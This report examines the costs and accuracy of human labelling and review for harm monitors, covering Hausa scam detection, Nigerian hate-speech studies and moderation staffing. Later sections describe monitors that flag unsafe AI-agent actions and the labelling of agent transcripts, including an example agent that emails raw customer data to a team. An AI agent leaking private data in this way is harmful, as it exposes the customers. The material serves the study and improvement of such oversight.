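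The survey also covered 33 recent projects in which people had labelled data chosen by active learning, usually by uncertainty sampling with a small language model. Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful and active learning effective in 67%. These figures may be too favourable, because the survey team had invited some 600 authors of papers on active learning. Even so, respondents complained that nobody can reliably predict how much a project will save, which makes the method hard to budget for. Some also pointed out that it can't help in languages with almost no digital text, where there is nothing to choose from.

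### Choosing which alarms people review

After launch, the company also has to decide which alarms its staff should check first. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied this for monitors that read the record of an AI agent's actions and flag unsafe behaviour. Across four combinations of monitor and test set, 39% to 58% of the alarms were false. The researchers wanted to put likely false alarms first in the queue without labelling any alarms for training.

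Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from known examples of one class and a mixture of unlabelled examples. Here the known examples are safe agent records, 40 for each combination, and the alarms are the unlabelled mixture. In the standard version, the known examples are a random sample of all examples in their class. If a fraction c of safe records is known, the chance that a record x is known to be safe is

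P(known | x) = c × P(safe | x).

A classifier that separates known safe records from unlabelled ones then ranks records in the same order as one that separates safe from unsafe. The formula does not hold for false alarms, because the monitor accepted the known safe records but flagged the false alarms, which are also safe. A simple classifier could therefore learn to copy the monitor's mistakes.

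Yan and colleagues first shift the known safe records towards the boundary between accepted and flagged records and reduce the penalty for ranking a plausible false alarm as safe. They then train several rankers, teach a single model their typical ordering and adjust it using similarities between records.

The 510 alarms in the main test included 239 false ones. When reviewers could check only 27 alarms, an average of 22.7 of those the method selected were false over three training runs, compared with 12 when reviewers followed the order of the monitor's own scores. A random choice of 27 would contain 12.7 on average, so the monitor's scores were no better than random choice. A 7-billion-parameter language model that reread each record found 18. On a larger set of 4,054 alarms, the method found 94 false alarms in the first 5%, compared with 66 for the best existing method the researchers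 tested.

This approach is attractive for rare contexts because safe records are easy to collect, but it only partly meets the company's needs. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 92% of the alarms in the earlier example are false, so staff can find false alarms by picking almost any alarm. They would gain more from a ranking that puts genuine scams first. Ranking alarms also cannot reveal scams that the monitor never flagged.

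### The cold start

Active learning is least reliable at the start, when the classifier has learned little about the new context. Suppose the company has 100,000 Hausa messages, of which 160 are scams, and people label the 1,000 that the English monitor scores highest. They will find 96 scams if the monitor works well enough in Hausa to put 60% of them in that group, but only one or two if its scores are no better than chance. Balani and Panda's English-trained probe scored close to chance on their harder Amharic test.

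Uncertainty sampling can fail in the same way. If Hausa scams get low scores, as harmful Hausa prompts often did with Oppong and colleagues' English probe, the messages scored nearest 0.5 are probably not scams. Diversity sampling doesn't need accurate scores, but it needs a model that represents Hausa well enough to distinguish different kinds of messages.

Further rounds of labelling may not correct a bad first batch. If that batch contains only fertiliser scams, the retrained monitor will give higher scores to fertiliser scams and find more of them. Its results on the messages it selects will improve, but fake charity appeals will keep their low scores and annotators will never see them.

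The company therefore needs a starting set that does not depend on the monitor's scores. Kirk and colleagues used keywords to choose theirs. For categories with almost no public data, such as self-harm, Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write examples from templates that varied the narrator, setting and style. These synthetic examples helped when real ones were scarce, but adding many unchecked ones later made the classifier worse.

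A prompted classifier, which needs no Hausa labels, can now search for likely scams too. It has blind spots, so the company should also use user reports, scams collected by Hausa speakers and some randomly chosen messages in every batch. Random messages are an inefficient way to find scams, but they are the only part of the batch in which every kind of scam has a known chance of appearing.

### Why chosen labels make a misleading test

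After several rounds, the company might have 1,000 labelled Hausa messages, but using some of them as a test set could give misleading results. With certainty sampling, measured recall could be 100% even if the monitor misses most scams. If every labelled message scored above the alarm threshold, the monitor caught every scam in the test set. Uncertainty sampling tends to make the monitor look worse than it is, because it fills the test set with borderline messages, on which the monitor makes more mistakes than on ordinary traffic. Both rules usually also make scams more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, which distorts precision.

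Weighting the labels, as in score-based sampling, often can't correct these results. If a rule always takes the 50 most uncertain messages, the others have no chance of being selected, so no weights can make the sample representative. The Federal Reserve rule gives almost every message some chance, but a scam with a score of 0.001 would count as 1,000 messages in the test.

Each example's chance of being selected also changes every time the company retrains the monitor, so the company would have to record these chances in each round. A simpler option is to draw a separate test sample with fixed chances of selection before active learning starts, and never train on it. Active learning can then reduce the number of training labels the company needs, but not the number of test labels.

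## Studies of human review on whole platforms

After the company has trained and tested its Hausa monitor, people still have to check the alarms every day. If the service handles 100,000 Hausa messages a day and the monitor flags 1% of them, reviewers judge 1,000 messages a day, or 365,000 a year. That is more than twice the 154,000 random labels needed to measure recall once to within 5 points at a prevalence of 0.16%. Labels for building and testing a monitor are mostly needed only occasionally in each context, whereas the number of reviews grows with traffic.

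Every review produces an oversight label that can go into the next training set, although these labels cover only flagged messages. Better training also reduces the number of reviews. If 5,000 new training labels let the monitor catch the same scams while flagging 0.5% of 100,000 daily messages instead of 1%, reviewers have 500 fewer messages to check each day. If a label costs as much as a review, the new labels pay for themselves in ten days.

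### Why the evidence comes from social media

Most of the public evidence about this daily work comes from social media. Conversations with AI systems are private, and outsiders seldom learn what a monitor flagged. Social media posts are public, and before its sale in late 2022 Twitter (now X) let outside researchers collect them in bulk. One group saved every public tweet from a 24-hour period in September 2022, so researchers can estimate how much harm a monitor would miss across the platform. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish moderation figures by language.

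Monitoring an AI system differs from reviewing posts on a platform in several ways. A post can reach thousands of people over many hours, so a platform can start with the posts that are spreading fastest. A chatbot's reply usually goes to one person, who may need only that reply to start sending phishing letters. Readers report bad posts, but someone who has asked a chatbot for a phishing letter won't report the answer. But the chat company can block a reply before anyone sees it. Findings about how well classifiers rank rare harm and how many items a person can review in an hour probably apply to AI systems better than findings about how far harmful posts spread.

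Some direct evidence suggests that AI systems have the same unevenness between languages. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) measured how often the moderation layer of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot stepped in when users asked about elections. For questions about the EU elections, the rate was 93% in English and 23% in Greek. For questions about the US elections, it was 96% in English and 20% in German. German has plenty of text and labelled data, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain the German figure. A technical oversight or an unclear decision at Microsoft could produce such a gap.

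### Random tweets from Nigeria

The 0.16% prevalence in the earlier examples comes from Nigerian Twitter. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) collected 2.2 billion tweets from users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. About 77% of the tweets were in English, 7% in Nigerian Pidgin and 1% in Hausa. Three annotators labelled each of 30,000 random tweets, and only 49 were hateful.

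The team tested classifiers on these random tweets and on two easier sets. One set was held out from the classifier's own training data. The other combined 200 high-scoring tweets from each of ten classifiers, and about half of these were hateful. The table shows average precision. NaijaXLM-T is a multilingual model that the team trained further on Nigerian tweets, and Perspective is a widely used commercial service that scores text for toxicity.

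| Classifier | Held-out tweets | High-scoring tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T, trained on Nigerian labels | 83% | 89% | 34% |
| XLM-T, trained on US labels | 84% | 52% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | – | 60% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | – | 60% | 3% |

The best classifiers scored between 83% and 90% on curated data and 34% on representative data. Much of this drop occurs because hateful tweets are rare in representative data, and 34% is still about 200 times the score of a random ranking. But an operator could not rely on the classifier to delete tweets by itself, because no threshold gave both precision and recall above 50%.

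The classifier trained on US labels did well on US posts but was almost useless in Nigeria. It gave very high hate scores to tweets containing a Hausa phrase for "How are you", because one of the words is spelled like an antisemitic slur in English. A Hausa monitor trained on English data could make a similar mistake with an ordinary word for a payment. The GPT-3.5 result is now mainly of historical interest, since current models are far stronger and the prompt did not define hate speech.

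### Finding hateful tweets with keywords and with scores

Tonneau and colleagues also compared two ways of finding hateful tweets for training. In the first, they paired 89 slurs and insults with the names of groups that Nigerians often attack, and took up to four tweets for each pair. They added ordinary tweets that mentioned each group so that the classifier would not learn to treat the name itself as hateful. This gave 1,607 tweets, about a third of them hateful.

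They then switched to certainty sampling, a form of active learning that picks high-scoring items. They trained a classifier on the keyword tweets, used it to score 100 million unlabelled tweets, and had annotators label 100 from the top tenth. They added the new labels to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process 25 times. About a quarter of the resulting 2,405 tweets were hateful.

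The keyword and certainty samples contained very different kinds of hate. A word from the list appeared in 92.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword sample, 27.5% of those in the certainty sample and 6% of those in the random sample (about three of 49). When the team trained classifiers on samples of equal size with the same share of hate, those trained on the certainty sample did better on random tweets than those trained on the keyword sample. The advantage was largest for models with no earlier training on African languages.

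### How much of the traffic people have to read

If classifiers are too inaccurate to act alone, people have to read what they flag. Solving the earlier precision formula for the share of traffic flagged gives the amount of reading:

share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision.

In the Nigerian data, reviewing the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would catch about 60% of the hateful tweets, and reviewing the top 10% would catch 76%. Precision is the share of hateful tweets caught, multiplied by their prevalence (0.16%) and divided by the share of all tweets reviewed. It is about 10% in the first case (0.6 × 0.0016/0.01) and about 1% in the second (0.76 × 0.0016/0.1). Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, of which some 1,470 would be hateful at this prevalence.

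| Tweets, ranked by score | Tweets to read per day | Hateful tweets found | Tweets read for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 9,200 | 880 | 10 |
| Next 9% | 82,800 | 240 | 350 |
| Remaining 90% | 828,000 | 350 | 2,300 |

A reviewer reading tweets at random would find one hateful tweet in every 625, so the classifier's ranking saves less than half of the work in the second row. Most of its benefit comes from the first 1%. These figures are rough because the random sample contained few hateful tweets. A recall of 60% on 49 tweets has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%, and the difference between 60% and 76% is about eight tweets.

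In most other languages, reviewers would have to read more to catch the same share. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau and colleagues repeated the calculation for eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Reading 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most of these languages and countries. Reading 10% would catch 70% to 90% in most, but only 40% in Turkish. Ten percent of a day's tweets was 19,300 in Kenya and 5.1 million in English. If one person can read 800 a day, reading that many would take about 24 people for Kenya and 6,400 for English.

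The same study gives a reason to doubt that more labels alone would reduce how much reviewers must read. Across the 12 languages and countries, detection was no better where researchers had published more labelled data. The best average precision was 10% in English, which had 590,142 public labels, and 38% in French, which had 18,071. Detection was better where the published datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked (correlation 0.76). In German tweets, for instance, 66% of the hate was political, a kind that most datasets cover poorly. The study covers only 12 cases, and the label counts leave out the private data used to train Perspective, which was the best classifier in most of them. Still, the result fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that more labels from a narrow source can make a classifier worse.

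### One day of Twitter in eight languages

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It uses tweets from the same day in September 2022 and covers the same languages and countries, but has more than twice as many labelled examples. For each language or country, the researchers drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 in a sample weighted towards tweets with more likes, replies and shares. Thirty-six annotators gave 1.6 million labels to 540,000 tweets.

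On average, 0.29% of tweets in a language were hateful and 0.025% were violently hateful. The average in *HATEDAY* was 0.7%, but that study also counted hate against political groups, which Twitter's policy did not cover. Even at the lower rate, users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages.

No classifier could identify these tweets reliably. Perspective was the best of the scoring classifiers in all eight languages, with an average precision of 31% in French, 11% in English, 8% in Arabic and 2% in Turkish. Many of its mistakes were insults that did not target a protected group. The researchers also gave GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and asked for a verdict on each tweet. It caught much of the hate but flagged so many harmless tweets that its precision was very low. Because it returned only a yes or no, the researchers could not use it to rank tweets. OpenAI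 has since released stronger models, so a prompted classifier might do better today.

The scoring classifiers ranked tweets well. Half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. By the formula above, reviewers who read that 3.2% would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read tweets at random.

### What happened to scams and hate

Five months after the tweets were posted, about 20% of the hateful ones were no longer online, including some that users had deleted themselves. Account suspensions explained less than half of these removals. After adjusting for language and other features of the tweet and its author, the researchers found no clear difference in the likelihood of removal between hateful and neutral tweets. However, scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to have been removed, and tweets with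 sexual content were 17 points more likely.

This is encouraging for a chat company that wants to catch scams, but Twitter's way of removing them may not work there. Almost all of the difference for scams came from suspended accounts, not deleted tweets. Spammers often use new accounts with few followers that post many times a day, and a platform can recognise that pattern in any language. A chat company can look for similar patterns in how an account uses its service, but a new customer who asks for one phishing letter shows no such pattern.

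Scams were also harder to label than hate. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, averaged 0.47 for hateful, offensive and neutral tweets but only 0.25 for scams, and 0.13 for scams in Indonesian. Of 80,000 random tweets, at least one annotator called 955 (1.2%) scams, at least two agreed on 148 (0.19%), and all three agreed on 34 (0.04%), so the measured prevalence depends on how many annotators must agree. If the company pays for one judgement per Hausa message instead of three, it will probably count far more messages as scams, many of them wrongly.

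### How much exposure reviewers could prevent

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a review team. A classifier scores every tweet, the system multiplies the score by the logarithm of one plus the tweet's early engagement, and moderators read down the list. If M moderators each read r tweets an hour for h hours, and k people read every tweet, the team covers

tweets reviewed per day = M × r × h / k.

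Each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators read each tweet, so each additional moderator adds 267 tweets a day. The researchers measured success by exposure, the share of engagement with hateful tweets that removing them promptly would prevent. They used engagement because a few tweets get most of it. Two thirds of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares ten minutes after posting, while the most popular 11% had 80% of the total.

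The staffing estimate is based on the number of moderators X reported for each language in autumn 2023. It assumes that 31% of them worked on hate speech, the category's share of manual decisions a year later. A team of that size would prevent 24.5% of exposure, averaged over the six languages with reported figures. It would make a meaningful difference in English, French and German and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Twitter probably had more moderators when users posted the tweets in September 2022, because X cut many jobs before it reported these figures.

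Preventing 80% of exposure would take many more people. The table gives yearly wage costs in millions of US dollars. The figures for English and the total were converted from shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of 5.08 billion dollars.

| | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure, three readers per tweet | 66 | 21 | 400 |
| Prevent 80% of exposure, one reader per tweet | 20 | 7 | 130 |
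| Find 80% of hateful tweets, three readers per tweet | 420 | 14 | 840 |

The costs in the first row equal 1.3% of revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global revenue, and the German law in force in 2022 allowed up to 50 million euros. The costs for English and German are well below those limits. The total for all eight languages is also below 10%, though not by a statistically reliable margin, and it exceeds the 6% limit in the EU's Digital Services Act.

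The estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for German is 8 to 30 million dollars. Finding 80% of the tweets should normally cost more than preventing 80% of exposure, but in the German column, and only there, it costs less. The simulation includes wages but no managers, training or software, and it assumes that reviewers always decide correctly and act before a tweet spreads. These choices lower the estimate. Having three readers per tweet raises it, since platforms often use one.

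The last row is the closer comparison for an AI company. Chat messages have no likes or shares to show which harmful ones matter most, so the company can't focus its review on a popular few. On Twitter, reviewing without this information roughly doubles the total cost.

The number of moderators needed varies widely between languages. About 1,000 moderators would greatly reduce exposure to hate in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result. Arabic had about nine times as many tweets, and the classifier was also worse at ranking Arabic hate. Lower wages offset part of the extra cost, because the study assumes $4.53 an hour for Arabic, based on prices in Egypt, and $15.15 for German. By the study's figures, English, French and German together would need about a tenth of the 21,665 moderators required for all eight languages.

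### Moderators per language in European filings

Platforms also allocate moderators unevenly across languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared moderator counts from 2023 and 2024 filings under the Digital Services Act with the volume of posts in each language. Relative to volume, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X.

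According to The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, which reports on the same study, 16 million people in the EU, or 14% of X's users there, used the platform without a moderator for their national language. X had one moderator for Bulgarian, which had about 92,000 tweets a day, and a similar number for Italian, which had 78 times as many tweets. Most platforms gave figures only for EU languages, so the filings provide little information about languages such as Hausa.

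X employed 27 moderators for every million English posts made each day. If each moderator reads 800 posts a day, they can check about 2% of English posts for all kinds of violation. Arabic had 7% as many moderators per post, or about two per million, enough to check 0.15%. On Nigerian Twitter, catching 60% of the hate required reading 1% of all tweets for hate alone.

The newest filings cover the second half of 2025 and are the first to follow a common template, which includes the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of the eight largest social media platforms. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest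 gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of its content, and without that record a platform can't tell whether its monitor fails in a particular language.

The overall figures are hard to interpret. For users' posts, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy but only 0.15% recall. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but 52% recall. Accuracy is again a poor measure of how well a platform detects rare harm. X reported 99% precision (rounded down) and 99% recall, far above what any public classifier achieved on random tweets. It also described nearly all its moderation actions as non-automated, although it took them almost instantly. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with consistency or completeness on every platform, so the filings are a poor basis for estimating how many labels a platform has or needs.

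### Working conditions in four low-resource languages

Moderator counts also don't show whether moderators can read the content they judge. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, covers Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It draws on interviews with moderators, company staff, users and language researchers, and on a survey of 562 frequent social media users.

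Moderators had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, or one about every 30 to 40 seconds over eight hours. This is similar to the rate of 100 an hour in the Twitter simulation. Their training usually lasted two weeks and relied on Western examples. Companies often assigned them posts in varieties of their language they did not know well. A Tunisian might review posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans handled most Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania, partly because the contractors did not want to arrange visas.

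The right label could depend on the country as well as the language, so a label from one country may be wrong in another even when the words are identical. TikTok let Kenyans post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but required moderators to remove the same content from Tanzania. Some moderators could not remember which rule applied where.

Some companies reduced the need for speakers by translating posts. One social media company machine-translated Quechua into Spanish for review. In the Tamil case, moderators received posts in English translation without being told the original language. Former Quechua moderators said they had left harmful posts online because the Spanish policy contained no equivalent of the posts' terms. Some users had noticed the gap and switched to Quechua when they expected a platform to remove the same message in Spanish.

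Elswah and colleagues did not measure error rates, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to be interviewed. But the interviews cast doubt on the simulation's assumption that reviewers always decide correctly. Moderators' decisions also become training data for automated systems, so a Kenyan moderator's misreading of a Tanzanian phrase can cause the monitor to keep making the same mistake.

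The researchers found that one platform, the Tanzanian forum JamiiForums, worked differently. It assigns moderators to posts from their own country and relies little on automation. Users were largely satisfied with it, but the forum has only three million users.

### Whether money or technique is the limit

Tonneau and colleagues conclude from the Twitter simulation that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources rather than because of technical limits. Their evidence is strongest for English, French and German, where existing classifiers and a few thousand moderators could prevent most exposure to hate at a cost well below the maximum fines. Twitter's treatment of scams also suggests that it could act on a category of content when it wanted to.

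However, maximum fines are a poor predictor of what a company will spend. The EU's first fine under the Digital Services Act was a one-off penalty of 120 million euros against X for breaching transparency rules. Moderating all eight languages to the 80% standard would cost about 400 million dollars every year. In 2022, Germany already had a law requiring removal, yet hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages.

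For Arabic and Turkish, the cost of human review is hard to separate from the quality of the classifier. At the same recall, a classifier with twice the precision needs half as many reviewers. Perspective does not support Turkish, and much of the total cost goes to paying people to make up for how poorly it ranks Turkish content. Better training labels might achieve the same result for less money.

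The study also left out the languages with the greatest shortages, because it included only those with at least one public hate-speech dataset. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in low-resource languages, argues that more data would not be enough for such languages, because developers designed current language models and text-processing methods around English, and these methods handle complex word forms and mixed-language messages badly. It also blames technology companies for investing little in markets that earn them little, which supports part of the argument about resources.

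Wages are a small obstacle for the company if its monitor ranks Hausa messages well. If it ranks them as well as the best classifier ranked Nigerian tweets, one or two people reading the top 1% of 100,000 daily messages can catch 60% of the scams. Catching the same share would take about 75 people, reading 60,000 messages a day between them, if the monitor's Hausa scores are no better than chance.

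## What annotation projects report paying

A Hausa speaker costs the company the same hourly wage whether the work is checking alarms or labelling messages for a training set. The price of a useful label depends on how many messages people have to read to get it:

cost of one harmful example = (price per judgement × judgements per item) / share of items found harmful.

At $20 an hour and 30 seconds per message, a judgement costs about $0.17, and a message that three people label costs $0.50. If 0.16% of messages are harmful, each harmful example in a random sample costs about $310. If the company selects likely scams first and this raises the harmful share to 25%, each harmful example costs $2.

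### Pay and working speed

Projects often mention payment without giving an amount. *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of online gender-based violence in Levantine Arabic, Swahili and African French, for example, paid its annotators through partner civil society organisations. Tonneau and colleagues report that annotators for *HATEDAY* received $5 to $24 an hour after deductions, depending on their country, education and experience.

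At 36 seconds per item, the speed assumed in the Twitter simulation, those wages come to 5 to 24 cents per judgement. The table applies the formula with three judgements per item. Its last row is an assumption about what a doctor, lawyer or security specialist might charge for a difficult case.

| Pay and time per judgement | Cost per item | Harmful example at 0.16% | At 4% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
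| $5 an hour, 36 seconds | $0.15 | $94 | $3.75 | $0.60 |
| $20 an hour, 30 seconds | $0.50 | $313 | $12.50 | $2.00 |
| $24 an hour, 36 seconds | $0.72 | $450 | $18 | $2.88 |
| $150 an hour, 5 minutes | $37.50 | $23,400 | $938 | $150 |

The share of harmful items affects the cost far more than the wage does. Paying the lowest *HATEDAY* wage instead of the highest cuts the cost by a factor of about five, while labelling a sample that is 25% harmful instead of a random one cuts it by a factor of 156. Using experts to search random traffic is too expensive, but a small set of expert labels can be cheap. At the assumed rate and one judgement each, the 250 to 450 expert labels in Google's advertising experiments would cost $3,100 to $5,600. The 100,000 crowd labels they replaced would cost about $17,000 at $0.17 each.

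The definition of harm changes the price too. In a pilot for *AfriHate*, most of the Hausa tweets were neutral, even though the team had collected them with hateful and abusive keywords. One reason was that "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Native speakers therefore first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive, and three annotators then labelled each one. The final Hausa dataset has 6,644 tweets, of which 343 are hateful and 2,336 abusive. If the first pass counts as a fourth judgement, and each judgement takes 30 seconds at $20 an hour, the dataset would cost about $13 per hateful tweet, or $1.65 per hateful or abusive tweet. Both figures are too low because they omit the time spent reading tweets that native speakers did not pick.

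### What it costs to start in a new language

For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of Facebook posts before Myanmar's 2020 election. Local partners advertised for annotators, interviewed the first 12 applicants and hired eight. The team wrote guidelines in English and Burmese and sent them to lawyers in Yangon, who asked for a complete list of protected characteristics instead of a few examples. An expert in Myanmar politics held a 90-minute training session. Every annotator received a laptop and an internet connection.

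The annotators worked in pairs for four days. Each day, both members of a pair labelled the same 100 posts, then met with the trainer to discuss disagreements. After that, one person labelled each remaining post. The 5,646 posts therefore took about 7,250 judgements, or 60 hours of work at 30 seconds each. At $20 an hour, that is about $1,200. Eight laptops at $300 each would cost twice as much, and the interviews, guidelines, training and meetings would add to the total.

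*AfriHate* had other expenses of this kind. The marketplaces Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific had no annotators available for African languages, so the team trained native speakers and recruited a lead for each language to control quality. It also built its own software to identify the language of tweets, since existing tools often failed on African social media posts. *ALTO* lost some continuity when one of its Swahili annotators left partway through and was replaced.

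Suppose writing and translating the Hausa guidelines, recruiting and training annotators, and meeting to discuss disagreements take 150 hours at $20 an hour, or $3,000. If labelling costs another $0.50 per message, the average cost per message for n messages is $0.50 + $3,000/n.

| Messages labelled | Cost of labelling | Fixed cost | Average per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $100 | $3,000 | $15.50 |
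| 2,700 | $1,350 | $3,000 | $1.61 |
| 6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $1.00 |
| 154,000 | $77,000 | $3,000 | $0.52 |

The second row is the number of training, tuning and test labels that Röttger and colleagues used for a Spanish model with 200 training examples. At that size, fixed costs make up more than two thirds of the total cost, and they exceed the cost of labelling until the dataset reaches 6,000 messages. A company that has already hired and trained a Hausa team can therefore add a few hundred labels for little extra money. Paying less for each label would hardly affect the budget for a small dataset.

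Some projects also collect many judgements on each item. Azime and colleagues had three native speakers label every *AfriGuard* prompt as safe or unsafe. Three native speakers and a language coordinator then voted on its harm category. At seven judgements per prompt, the 1,964 Hausa prompts needed about 13,700 judgements. These would take 115 hours at 30 seconds each, excluding the time annotators spent checking the scenarios and correcting the translations.

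### Protecting annotators

Selecting likely scams makes examples cheaper, but it also exposes annotators to more harmful messages per hour. At a prevalence of 0.16%, someone who reads 120 random messages an hour sees about one harmful message every five hours. If 25% of the messages are harmful, they see 30 an hour. That rate may be tolerable for fake fertiliser offers but not for threats or descriptions of abuse.

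One precaution is to let annotators opt out of sensitive tasks, as Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) did in *Lost in Localization* when they built RabakBench, a safety test for the languages of Singapore. Another is to limit the daily workload. In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar gave six volunteers 100 dialogues a day, mainly so that they had time to label them well. Platform moderators review at least seven times as many items a day.

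A daily limit doesn't necessarily raise the price of a label much, but it makes large samples slow to label. If three annotators each read the same 100 messages a day, 1,000 messages take ten working days. At that rate, the 154,000 messages needed to measure recall to within 5 points would take about six years. A larger team would be faster, but would require recruiting and training more people.

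### When annotators disagree

Agreement in *AfriHate* ranges from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu, with Hausa at 0.75. The measure is a version of kappa in which chance agreement is one divided by the number of categories. With three categories, 0.75 means about 83% of pairs of annotators gave a tweet the same label, and 0.46 means 64%.

The number of judgements needed rises quickly as agreement falls. If each annotator is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right only 78% of the time, and it takes nine annotators to reach 90%. Using nine annotators instead of three raises the price per message from $0.50 to $1.50, and the labels are still less accurate than those from three annotators who are each right 90% of the time.

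When harm is rare, the company can save money by asking for extra judgements only where they matter. Suppose annotators recognise 90% of scams and mistakenly mark 1% of harmless messages as scams. The table compares three ways to label 100,000 messages, 160 of which are scams.

| Procedure | Cost | Scams found | Harmless messages labelled as scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | $16,700 | 144 | 998 |
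| Three annotators, majority vote | $50,000 | 156 | 30 |
| One annotator, then two more if the first says "scam" | $17,000 | 143 | 20 |

The third procedure costs about $120 per scam, compared with $320 when three annotators label every message. It misses any scams that the first annotator overlooks, so the company would also need a second annotator to check a random sample of the messages marked harmless before using the labels to measure recall.

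The cost of each positive example also depends on how many annotators must agree. At $0.50 per tweet, labelling the sample of 80,000 random tweets described earlier would cost $40,000. That is $42 per scam if one annotator's judgement is enough, $270 under majority vote and about $1,180 if all three must agree. Tie-breaking rules also affect the cost per example. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), when four *AfriHate* annotators split evenly in Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya or Yorùbá, "hate" took priority over the other labels. This yields more hateful examples for the same money, but some of them are tweets that half the annotators did not consider hateful.

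High agreement can also be misleading. In Myanmar, agreement within pairs rose from 69% on the first day to 93% on the fourth. But each annotator called between 10 and 76 of their 100 posts hateful on the first day, and between 0 and 12 on the fourth. Two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree on most posts by chance. Given how often each annotator used the label, chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement on the first day and 90% on the fourth. The meetings clearly taught the annotators to use the label more sparingly, but it is much less certain that they taught them to pick the same posts.

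Extra judgements do not help when groups apply different standards. Ajayi and colleagues asked three people from Nigeria and three from India to relabel 1,095 English dialogues that Western annotators had labelled. The number of unsafe dialogues rose from 501 to 959. The new rule was stricter, with three votes out of six enough to make a dialogue unsafe, and classifiers had originally labelled two of the five categories. But in the three categories that people had originally labelled, the unsafe share still rose from 49% to 95%. The new annotators often considered it unsafe for a chatbot to ignore a user's insult or prejudice, even if its reply was polite. Only the company can decide whether its policy treats such replies as harmful, and it should do so before paying for labels.

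### Transcripts of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in steps, such as searching a database, writing a file or sending an email. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent reads customer records, saves them to a working file and sends an email, but the email contains the raw customer data. Each step looks reasonable alone, so an annotator has to know the steps that came before it.

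Their 357 transcripts average 8.3 steps, and the longest has 25. If an annotator reads an eight-step transcript in order at 30 seconds per step, labelling it takes four minutes and costs $1.33. If the company hands out the steps separately, perhaps to get independent labels, annotators have to reread the earlier steps each time, so a transcript of T steps takes T(T + 1)/2 readings. Eight steps then take 36 readings, or 18 minutes, and 25 steps take 325 readings, or 2.7 hours. Real steps can take much longer than 30 seconds because they may contain code, long documents or database results.

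Projects reduce this work by having software label the data first. Dhodapkar and Pishori labelled 85% of the 2,947 steps with fixed rules and the rest with a language model, then reviewed a sample themselves. The rules were based on which tools the agent had used and how sensitive the files were, but not on the content of emails, so an agent that had carefully removed personal details could still be labelled as committing a violation. All 100 transcripts of research and communication tasks were labelled as violations, which may be due to the rules as much as to the agent's behaviour.

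People checked more of the labels in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor that tries to stop agents before they do damage. GPT-5.1 proposed labels for three existing sets of transcripts, and two people independently reviewed where the first dangerous step occurred. They chose exactly the same step in 80% to 88% of cases and were within one step of each other in 90% to 95%. Settling their disagreements changed 5% to 9% of the labels. If both reviewers saw the model's proposal, it may have drawn them towards the same answer. The timing results also exclude transcripts in which the team could not identify a clear first dangerous step, so disagreement is likely to be higher on ordinary transcripts.

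It is cheaper to use people only for disputes and test labels. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) had two language models label 9,203 agent steps, then settled the models' disagreements themselves and checked all 1,436 test records, on which human agreement reached 92%. Each label shows whether the agent should act, ask the user or refuse, based on 14 patterns. For example, the agent should ask if two files have the name it was given. The right label can also depend on the user's profile, so an annotator has to read that as well as the previous steps. One fictional user wants to confirm every irreversible action, while another has approved routine ones in advance. People did not systematically check the training labels on which both models agreed, so mistakes that the models shared probably remained.

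### Machine labels and their accuracy outside English

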